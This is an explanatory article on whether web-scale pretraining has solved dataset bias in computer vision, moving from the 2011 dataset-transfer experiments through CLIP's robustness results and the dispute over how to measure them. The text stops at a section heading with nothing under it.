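# Has web-scale pretraining solved the dataset bias problem?

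## What dataset bias is and what web-scale data was expected to change

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset contains and the visual world it is meant to represent. The term comes from computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images. These programs learn from large sets of example images, and researchers usually test them on other images from the same set. If the set shows cars only from the side, a program can score well and still miss a car driving towards the camera.

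For most of the 2010s, the standard training set was ImageNet, about 14 million pictures that people had sorted under dictionary terms. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Training a general model on millions to billions of images from the web is called web-scale pretraining. It raised hopes that dataset bias would shrink or even vanish, since a huge sample of the web should look more like the world than one put together by a few researchers.

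"Bias" more familiarly means social bias, which concerns the treatment of groups of people, as when a photo collection shows nearly all doctors as men. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, distinguish the two kinds of bias with the example of a set of indoor furniture photographs, which is mostly free of social bias but represents the world very badly because it contains no animals, streets or weather. A collection with hardly any pictures from Africa may have both kinds of bias, but fixing one does not fix the other.

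Even the narrower notion needs a reference point. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, the 2011 paper from which most later work starts, Torralba and Efros pointed out that a person and a bird moving through the same place see different worlds. They therefore took the observer to be a person and the task to be recognizing common objects in the surroundings people typically encounter. They still had to rely on indirect checks, because measuring a dataset's bias directly would require comparing it with the visual world, and putting the visual world on a computer means collecting another dataset, which may have biases of its own.

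### The 2011 experiments

Torralba and Efros's best-known check is a game called "Name That Dataset", in which players see images and guess which collection they came from. The twelve collections were COIL-100, which shows household objects on a black background; Caltech-101, Caltech-256, MSRC, UIUC cars, Corel, PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe and 15 Scenes; and Tiny Images, ImageNet and SUN09, which were mined from the internet. Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right, though the players were matching groups of three especially distinctive images. The two researchers also ran the game at a conference that year, and the winner made no mistakes.

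They then had a computer play. They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes with flat boundaries, on 1,000 random images from each dataset. Its input was a crude description of each image, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or a summary of its edges. Tested on 300 new images per dataset, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% (one in twelve) for guessing. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

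Part of that 39% is expected, because COIL-100 images have recognisable black backgrounds, and some datasets were built to capture city scenes while others were built to capture single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five datasets, and the classifier reached 61% against a chance level of 20%. The cars differed visibly between datasets. Caltech-101 tended to show them from the side, ImageNet tended to include racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

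To test whether models could cope with each dataset's distinctive look, Torralba and Efros took six datasets with labelled cars and people (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC), trained a model on each, and tested every model on all six. One task was to classify whole images by whether they contained the object, and the other was to locate the object within an image. They scored the models by average precision, a number out of 100 that is high when true examples rank above false ones.

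| Task | Same dataset for training and test | Average on the other five | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, whole image | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car, position | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person, whole image | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Person, position | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

(For car position Torralba and Efros print a drop of 48%, but their own averages give 38%.)

These averages partly reflect the fact that some test sets are easier than others. The PASCAL model for whole images of people scored 20.7 on PASCAL but averaged 27.1 on the other test sets, because Caltech-101 and MSRC contain easy pictures. It is fairer to hold the test set fixed and change only the training set. The individual scores then still show a strong advantage for training and testing on the same dataset. In 20 of the 24 combinations of task and test set, the model trained on the matching dataset scored highest, and in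 the other four it was less than two points behind. Some of the gaps are very large. A model trained on MSRC cars scored 68.4 on MSRC but only 9.3 on SUN09, where the model trained on SUN09 scored 28.2.

Torralba and Efros suspected four causes:

- **Selection bias:** collectors prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
- **Capture bias:** photographers take pictures of an object in similar ways. An image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.
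- **Label bias:** annotators draw the line between categories differently, for example between "grass" and "lawn".
- **Negative set bias:** a dataset also has to show what is not a car or a boat, and it samples that "rest of the world" thinly. If nearly every picture of water has a boat in it, a model can learn to detect water.

Torralba and Efros also worked out how much training images from one dataset are worth when a model is tested on another. If a model needs *n* images from the test's own dataset to reach some score, and *n*/α images from a different dataset to reach the same score, then each image from the different dataset is worth α images from the test's own. This value was below 1 for every pair of different datasets. On the PASCAL car test, a LabelMe image was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL image. They calculated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars would take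 about 50,000 cars from LabelMe.

By this measure, images from other datasets still help a little. But Torralba and Efros also warned that adding images whose biases don't match the test set makes a classifier less effective, and Khosla, Zhou and colleagues measured this harm in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*. They trained car classifiers on four datasets separately, then on all four pooled. Pooling lowered the score on every test set: from 65.0 to 59.0 on PASCAL, from 59.7 to 54.9 on SUN09, from 99.5 to 93.6 on Caltech-101 and from 73.1 to 72.2 on LabelMe. Part of the reason is probably that the classifiers were linear. A linear classifier has a single boundary, and one that compromises between four datasets fits none of them perfectly.

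Khosla and colleagues modeled every dataset as a biased sample of one common visual world. They wrote the classifier weights for dataset *i* as a sum, *w*ᵢ = *w* + Δᵢ, where *w* is common to all datasets and Δᵢ is specific to dataset *i*. On datasets left out of training, a classifier using only *w* beat an ordinary one trained on the pooled data in 24 of 25 comparisons, though the average gain was only 2.8%.

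The 2011 paper left the field with two measures: whether a classifier can tell datasets apart, and whether training on one dataset carries over to another. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) found that one can worsen while the other improves. When they replaced the older hand-designed image descriptions with features from a deep neural network, twelve datasets became easier to tell apart. Yet the score of a car model trained on ETH80, a set of toy objects, rose from about 25 to 93.5 on photographs from another collection. The ETH80 cow model lost over 90% of its score when tested outside ETH80 with either kind of feature. Tommasi and colleagues concluded that the new features could not be expected to solve dataset bias fully.

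### The web collections

Torralba and Efros noted that automatically gathered datasets had fared better than hand-picked ones, and suggested that dataset builders start with a large pool of unlabelled images and label it afterwards. They did not think that collecting images from the internet would remove bias by itself, and their results supported this view, since most of the datasets that transferred poorly had come from the internet.

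The collections that followed were far larger, and most had no manual labels. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) released almost 100 million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Others used alt-text, the description that a web page's author attaches to an image for readers who cannot see it. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) gathered 12 million pairs of images and alt-text. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) and *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) collected billions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *WIT* (Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues, 2021) used Wikipedia. For ImageNet, by contrast, people checked the images one category at a time (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

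| Dataset | Source | Size | Filtering | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr uploads, 2004–2014, with Creative Commons licences | 99.2 million photos | Almost none; left out items that users had marked "screenshot" or "other" | Thomee and colleagues |
| CC | Web images with alt-text | 12.4 million pairs | Rules on image size, shape and wording; text had to overlap with machine-made image tags | Changpinyo and colleagues |
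| LAION (English part) | Common Crawl | 2.32 billion pairs | Kept pairs that a CLIP model scored at 0.28 or more for similarity | Schuhmann and colleagues |
| DataComp (DataComp-1B) | Common Crawl | 1.4 billion pairs out of 12.8 billion | Kept English pairs with high CLIP scores and images close to those in ImageNet | Gadre and colleagues |
| WIT | Wikipedia in 108 languages | 11.5 million images, 37.6 million image-text examples | Dropped small images, maps and icons; thinned out flags and logos | Srinivasan and colleagues |
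| ImageNet | Flickr and other search engines | 14.2 million images | Human annotators checked each label | Russakovsky and colleagues |

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes how ImageNet's makers searched for each dictionary term and kept an image only if a clear majority of annotators agreed that it fitted. Of the web collections, only YFCC is close to unfiltered. The LAION team's filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate image-text pairs across all languages. DataComp-1B is about as selective. Its makers sorted the pool into 100,000 groups of similar images and kept the groups nearest to ImageNet's training images, so it resembles ImageNet by design.

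YFCC also shows how hard it is to check that a collection represents anything beyond its source. Thomee and colleagues call YFCC representative of real-world photography, based on a comparison with another 100 million random Flickr items. The frequencies of subjects, cameras, dates and countries differed by 0.02 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that YFCC resembles Flickr, but the comparison doesn't measure how closely Flickr resembles the photographs that people take elsewhere, or account for the things that nobody photographs.

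### How CLIP learns from captions

Captions allowed training without a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP and built a dataset for it by looking for image-text pairs that matched any of 500,000 search terms. They took at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not crowd out the rest. (They called this dataset WIT, for WebImageText; it has nothing to do with the Wikipedia collection of the same name.)

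CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of *N* image-caption pairs. Radford and colleagues used *N* = 32,768.
2. The encoders compute an embedding for every image and every caption.
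3. The program compares each image with each caption by cosine similarity, which is high when two arrows point the same way. This gives a grid of *N* × *N* scores, with the true pairs on the diagonal.
4. It adjusts both encoders so that the *N* true pairs score higher and the other *N*² − *N* combinations, over a billion of them, score lower.

Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a scale factor that the model also learns. Training then minimises

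$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption *i*. The model only has to match captions with images, which Radford and colleagues found much more efficient to learn than producing captions.

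The same matching skill lets the model classify images without further training. To sort pictures of pets by breed, a user writes each breed's name into a sentence such as "A photo of a beagle". The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the model picks the breed whose sentence embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the test's own labelled images. On ImageNet, using the template "A photo of a" instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, level with a well-known network trained on all 1.28 million of its labelled examples.

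The car classifiers of 2011 learned from one collection's labelled pictures, so they could pick up that collection's biases as well as what cars look like. A zero-shot classifier does not train on the test's training set, so it cannot learn the dataset's biases from it, though its web data may have included similar pictures.

### Why scale and looser filtering looked promising

Changpinyo and colleagues made a case for looser rules for selecting captions. An earlier collection, Conceptual Captions, had kept only tidy captions because its makers wanted to train captioning systems, and this excluded much of what appears in the world. When the rules were relaxed, the word "mangosteen" went from 0 appearances to 212, "Zanzibar" from 0 to 1,138 and "jellyfish" from 456 to 2,901. But the captions were less accurate. Annotators judged 76.6% of a small sample a good fit, against 90.3% for the older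 set.

Web-scale data seems able to reduce three of the four causes of bias that Torralba and Efros listed. Hundreds of thousands of search terms yield a wider selection of images than a thousand categories. Free-text captions avoid forcing every image under one annotator's label. And CLIP contrasts each picture with 32,767 other captions at a time, a far richer sample of the "rest of the world" than the 2,000 negative images used to train a 2011 car classifier. Scale alone does not remove the fourth cause, capture bias. If people everywhere photograph mugs with the handle on the right, a billion pictures will show the same pattern. Collecting more images from the same source reduces chance gaps but not systematic ones, so any reduction in bias has to come from the variety that scale brings.

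The case for leaving data uncurated has also weakened. Gadre and colleagues trained the same model with the same computing budget on their whole pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and on the 1.4 billion kept by their best-performing filter. The model scored 72.3% on ImageNet when trained on the whole pool and 79.2% when trained on the filtered set. Some of that gain was expected because the filter favoured images resembling ImageNet, but the average over 38 varied tests also rose, from 62.1 to 66.3. Builders of web datasets now have a strong reason to select data, and any selection rule can introduce a bias.

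### Three meanings of "solved"

Whether web-scale pretraining has solved dataset bias depends on what one means by the term. On the most literal reading, the bias is gone when no classifier can identify which dataset an image came from. This is the "Name That Dataset" test, now usually called dataset classification. Web data does badly on it. Liu and He trained a network to classify images as coming from YFCC, CC or DataComp, and it was right for 84.7% of images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

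On a more practical reading, the question is whether models keep their accuracy on data gathered differently. This reading comes from the car and person tests, and it allows datasets to have a recognisable look as long as that doesn't reduce that accuracy. The early evidence was encouraging, since Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models were much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy.

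The most demanding reading is that the data cover the world in which people use the models, including its rare objects and less photographed places. Success on the other readings would not guarantee this. Two random halves of YFCC are interchangeable, and a model trained on one half will do just as well on the other, but both contain only what Flickr users chose to upload. Coverage is also the reading closest to the definition of dataset bias. It is the hardest to test because there is no unbiased picture of the world to compare the data with, a problem Torralba and Efros faced from the start. Researchers can only check for particular gaps, one kind of object or one region at a time.

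## How much more robust CLIP is than models trained on ImageNet

Torralba and Efros trained car models on one dataset and tested them on another. Researchers now run a similar check on models that sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, by collecting new pictures of those categories in a different way and measuring how far accuracy falls. A difference between a model's training data and its test data is called a distribution shift. The shift is natural if the test images are real, and synthetic if they were made by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or blur. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings and found that robustness to synthetic shifts at best weakly predicted robustness to natural ones. Tests on natural shifts are therefore the relevant ones for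 dataset bias.

### The five tests

Studies of CLIP mostly use the same five natural tests. The descriptions below follow *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), and the image counts come from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

| Test | ImageNet categories covered | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1,000 | Very little on purpose: its makers repeated ImageNet's own procedure, with small differences in the crowd workers' part |
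| ImageNet-R | 200 | Style: 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,000 | Style: 50,000 black-and-white sketches |
| ObjectNet | 113 (it has 313 in all) | Viewpoint, rotation and background: about 50,000 photographs of objects in unusual arrangements |
| ImageNet-A | 200 | Difficulty: 7,500 natural images that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong |

ImageNetV2 is the cleanest test of dataset bias because its makers tried to reproduce ImageNet without changing anything. It looks like the mildest test, but most ImageNet models still lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on it. People do about equally well on the old and new images, so the new ones aren't simply harder to recognise.

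ObjectNet is designed to test for capture bias, the sameness in how people photograph an object. ImageNet-A instead contains labelled pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, selected because a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network from the ResNet family of image models) misclassified them. This selection partly explains a low score on ImageNet-A for any model that resembles a ResNet-50.

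### Effective robustness

A model's accuracy on a shifted test is a poor measure of its robustness, because models that do better on ImageNet nearly always do better on the shifted test too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy for 219 models and found that a straight line fitted them with an *R*² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. In experiments with CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset with ten categories, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data moved it along the line but not off it. A method that raises accuracy on ImageNetV2 may therefore make a model more accurate in general without making it more robust.

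Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, while A's drops only 5.

Their solution is to compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They take a set of ordinary ImageNet models and fit a baseline function β, which turns ImageNet accuracy into expected accuracy on the shifted test. The effective robustness of a model *f* is whatever it scores beyond that:

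$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero. The fit is a straight line after a change of scale, because accuracy cannot go above 100% and a line drawn on the raw percentages eventually would. The usual scale is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

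Suppose the shift in this example halves ordinary models' odds of answering correctly (*w* = 1 and *b* = ln ½).

- **Model A:** An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Halved, they are 2 to 1, so β is 66.7%. The model scored 75%, which gives ρ = +8.3 points.
- **Model B:** An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Halved, they are 4.5 to 1, so β is 81.8%. The model scored 76%, which gives ρ = −5.8 points.

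So A is the more robust model, even though B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test. But a high ρ by itself doesn't make a model useful. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately perturbed images had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test made from video frames, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 without this training. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how much the training changes accuracy on the shifted test, which they call relative robustness.

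The straight line is an observed pattern, and it sometimes fails. On ImageNet-A, models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select the images score close to chance, and models stronger than it improve steeply, so the baseline bends at that point. Miller and colleagues found hardly any pattern on slides of breast tissue from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse after the shift. ρ is only meaningful where the baseline fits well, as it does on ImageNetV2.

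Before CLIP, almost nothing produced a high ρ on newly collected datasets. Among the more accurate models that Taori and colleagues tested, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than the rest. The three they single out had a ρ of only 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points, even though one of them was trained on a billion Instagram images. Another model, trained on 300 million images, had a ρ slightly below zero.

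### CLIP's results in 2021

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
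| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

The two models are matched on ImageNet accuracy, so β is the same for both and the difference in their accuracy on each test is also the difference in ρ. This is exact only for the two tests that cover all 1,000 categories. On the others, the baseline uses ImageNet accuracy on the shared categories, where the two models may differ slightly. CLIP's gains are far larger than the one or two points that earlier models achieved.

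These gains are not equally good evidence of robustness. The 74-point gain on ImageNet-A is the least informative, because the test is made up of images that a network similar to ResNet-101 misclassified. Training on web data doesn't guarantee a high score there either. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (*MoE-ViE*, 2026) trained a smaller CLIP-style model on web images that reached 67.5% on ImageNet but only 27.8% on ImageNet-A. The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are hard to interpret because a model trained on web images has probably seen many drawings and paintings.

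The ObjectNet result seems to me the most impressive of the five, because the dataset's images are photographs and weren't selected for having fooled a ResNet.

CLIP's gain over the ResNet is smallest on ImageNetV2 because the ResNet lost only 11.9 points there, which left less to recover. CLIP lost 6.1 points, about half as many. The odds of a right answer fell to 56% of their original value for the ResNet and 73% for CLIP.

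Averaged over seven tests (these five and two made from video frames), CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy after a shift. On the video tests, CLIP also has an advantage that has little to do with vision. One of them includes the category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet model's prediction counts as correct if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". A CLIP user can type "person" as a category. When Radford and colleagues wrote each test's own category names into the prompts, CLIP's accuracy rose by 26.9 points on that test and 8.3 on the other video test. It rose by 2.3 points on ObjectNet and didn't change on the other four tests.

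### What happens after training on ImageNet

OpenAI's announcement of CLIP compares an ImageNet-trained network to a student who revises only from past exam papers. Zero-shot CLIP hasn't been fitted to ImageNet, so its score there should be a fairer guide to how well it performs on other images. Radford and colleagues tested this idea by keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitting a linear classifier to its features, using ImageNet's labelled training images.

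Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4%, and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. It fell on the other four tests, by between 1.9 points (ImageNet-A) and 4.7 points (ImageNet-R). Almost all of the improvement was on pictures collected the way ImageNet's were.

Radford and colleagues concluded that the robustness benefit was almost entirely gone. That is true of effective robustness, but the adapted model would still score about 84% on ImageNet-R, compared with the ResNet-101's 37.7%. ρ fell mainly because the expected score is much higher for a model with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, for example, the adapted model's accuracy rose to about 76%, but it kept only 54% of its ImageNet odds, slightly less than the ResNet-101 did.

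Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers on between 1 and 128 labelled images per category, and CLIP's robustness advantage shrank gradually as the number grew. With 16 images per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Fine-tuning, which updates the network itself, has a similar effect. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning. It is less clear how much robustness survives fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than zero-shot ones but still significantly more robust than ordinary ImageNet models.

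Robustness also depends on the method of fine-tuning. WiSE-FT averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, applied both ordinary fine-tuning and WiSE-FT to CLIP models they had trained on LAION images. With ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, the average ρ over four of the tests (all but ImageNet-A) was −1.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.3 after WiSE-FT.

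### The dispute over the baseline

Shi and colleagues argue mainly that ImageNet accuracy is the wrong reference for judging the robustness of a model that never trained on ImageNet. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on 15 million image-caption pairs from YFCC, then tested all of them on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference. They then built a second reference test from held-out YFCC images, which they labelled by matching captions to ImageNet category names. Using accuracy on that test as the reference made the ImageNet models look more robust.

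Both results have the same explanation. A model usually does worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a low score after the shift, which the model easily beats. Part of CLIP's ρ could therefore come from an unusually low ImageNet score.

Shi and colleagues therefore put both accuracies into the baseline. If *x* is accuracy on ImageNet and *y* is accuracy on the test matching the other training set, then

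$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b,$$

which replaces the line with a plane. For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, average ρ over the four tests dropped from 5.96 points to zero. For the YFCC models it dropped from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also fits far better. Across 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation on ImageNet-R, and the two accuracies together explained 98%.

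Some of this result follows from the method, because Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to the same models they evaluated. Their check on models left out of the fit is more convincing. Average ρ for publicly available CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

The correction only works if the model's training data is known, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it directly to the 2021 model, whose data is private. It also assumes that both reference tests are much closer to the training data than the shifted tests are. *Interpreting CLIP* accepts that no model stands out when YFCC is used as a second reference, but it considers only shifts from ImageNet, where it concludes that most zero-shot CLIP models undoubtedly have an advantage.

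The two sides are largely answering different questions. Shi and colleagues show that CLIP's scores are about what one would predict from its accuracy on ImageNet and on web images together, which is evidence against the idea that its training method makes it unusually robust. But this doesn't change the accuracies, which matter more than ρ if "solved" is meant practically. Someone who needs a model to recognise a chair lying on its side still does far better with CLIP, which scores 72.3% on ObjectNet, than with the ImageNet model that scores 32.6%.

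### Uneven gains across visual factors

A model's average accuracy on a test can hide weaknesses on certain kinds of pictures. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 83 CLIP models, 32 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. It used ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's validation set with labels for what is unusual about each picture, such as the object's pose or size. For ten of these factors, it tested whether each model did better on the affected pictures than its overall accuracy would predict.

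On ImageNet-X, CLIP models were more robust than the others on six factors: colour, shape, texture, subcategory, and objects that appear larger or smaller than usual. They were about the same on background, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet, which is full of rotated objects, doesn't show that it handles odd poses particularly well, because ObjectNet changes backgrounds and viewpoints at the same time. ImageNet-X isolates single factors, but only in photographs that ImageNet's makers had already chosen.

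Robustness also depended on the source of the training data. Models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in shape, while those trained on OpenAI's data were more robust to changes in background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so adding more images from one source didn't remove its particular weaknesses.

### Scores in 2026

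The 2021 CLIP model is now well behind newer models. Zhang and colleagues at Meta compared their largest image encoder with the largest versions of two 2025 encoders, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder (PE). All three learned by matching images with text, and all the scores are zero-shot.

| Test | CLIP, 2021 (%) | SigLIP 2 (%) | PE (%) | MoE-ViE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
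| ImageNetV2 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| ObjectNet | 72.3 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 96.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.1 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 93.2 |

*IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller versions of the two 2025 encoders on ImageNet-Sketch. SigLIP 2 scored 76.0% and PE scored 73.5%, up from 60.2% for CLIP. Scores on ImageNet-R have little room left to improve, and error rates on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A have fallen by more than half since 2021.

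ImageNetV2 is the exception. Since 2021, encoders' scores on it have risen by about ten points, but their ImageNet scores have risen by about nine, so the gap has barely narrowed, from 6.1 points to a little over 5. Measured by odds, there has been no progress. The three newer models' odds of classifying an image correctly on ImageNetV2 are about 70% of their odds on ImageNet, compared with 73% for CLIP.

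A new encoder trained to imitate older ones can also be less robust than they are. Huang and colleagues trained an encoder to reproduce the features of three larger models, including PE. It scored 2.0 points below PE on ImageNet but 5.1 points below on average across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

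## Why CLIP is robust: training data against the other explanations

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways, so which difference made it robust cannot be determined from its scores alone. The cause matters for dataset bias because a training method that produced robustness by itself might work even on badly biased data, whereas robustness that comes from the data is limited to what the data covers.

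Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the training distribution (the kinds of images in the set), learning from captions instead of class labels, the sentences that describe each category at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with captions. They concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of the robustness.

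### Size, prompts and the contrastive loss

Training set size was the easiest explanation to rule out, because Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. CLIP's 400 million images help its accuracy, but adding more images of the same kind should not increase effective robustness.

To test the effect of prompts, Fang and colleagues ran a trained CLIP model with over a hundred prompt variations. They tried OpenAI's templates, bare class names and class names surrounded by random words, and they varied the number of templates and synonyms. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Blending a model's predictions with random guesses has the same effect, because random guessing is equally inaccurate on the original and shifted test sets.

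SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV provide an indirect test of whether the loss explains CLIP's robustness. These methods teach a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same picture, and networks trained this way on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. The test is indirect because these methods compare images with images, while CLIP compares images with text. A closer test used CLIP's own loss on all of ImageNet, with captions such as "A photo of a beagle". The model reached 76.6% on ImageNet and behaved like an ordinary classifier on the shifted tests. CLIP's loss therefore adds no robustness when the text contains nothing beyond the label.

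### Captions and labels on the same images

Real captions contain more than the label, and testing their effect requires images with both captions and labels. ImageNet comes without captions, but many of its images came from Flickr, and a 2011 release listed the web address of every image. Fang and colleagues took the 642,147 Flickr images in the 1,000 standard categories and retrieved each photo's title, description and tags. After dropping profane text and images outside the standard training set, they had 463,622 images with their original text, a dataset they called ImageNet-Captions. The median text is 17 words long, and 94% of the texts include the name of the image's category.

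They then trained the same image encoder in two ways, once with captions and CLIP's loss and once with labels. Training with labels gave much higher ImageNet accuracy, 48.7% against 31.5%. A fair comparison of robustness needs models of similar accuracy, so the caption model can be compared with label models trained on only part of the data.

| Test | Captions, all images (%) | Labels, 30% of images (%) | Labels, 40% of images (%) |
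|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5 | 29.3 | 33.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 9.1 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

The caption model's ImageNet accuracy lies between those of the two label models. If captions made it clearly more robust, it should beat both on the shifted tests. It beats both only on ObjectNet, by 1.2 points over the better one, and is worse than both on ImageNet-Sketch.

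All of these scores are low, and half a million captions is a small sample of language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions. With that encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

### CLIP-like results without a language model

The YFCC experiment approached the question from the other side. CLIP training on YFCC does produce robust models by the usual measure, so Fang and colleagues kept the images and removed most of the language:

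1. They started from a network that had learned from 14.8 million YFCC images with SimCLR, without seeing any captions.
2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the images that matched exactly one. This left 1.69 million images, about 11% of the total.
3. They trained the network on these images as an ordinary classifier, with the matched category as the label.

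The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all 14.8 million images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. Captions still supplied the labels and determined which images were used in the last step, but simple text matching was enough. Fang and colleagues think language helps mainly indirectly, because captions let researchers train on a wide range of images that nobody has labelled.

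In the experiment, two very different training methods gave about the same robustness on the same collection. Shi and colleagues object to using ImageNet accuracy as the only reference. Their objection does not undermine this result, but it means the experiment does not establish the broader claim that YFCC is better training data than ImageNet.

### Evidence that the training method matters too

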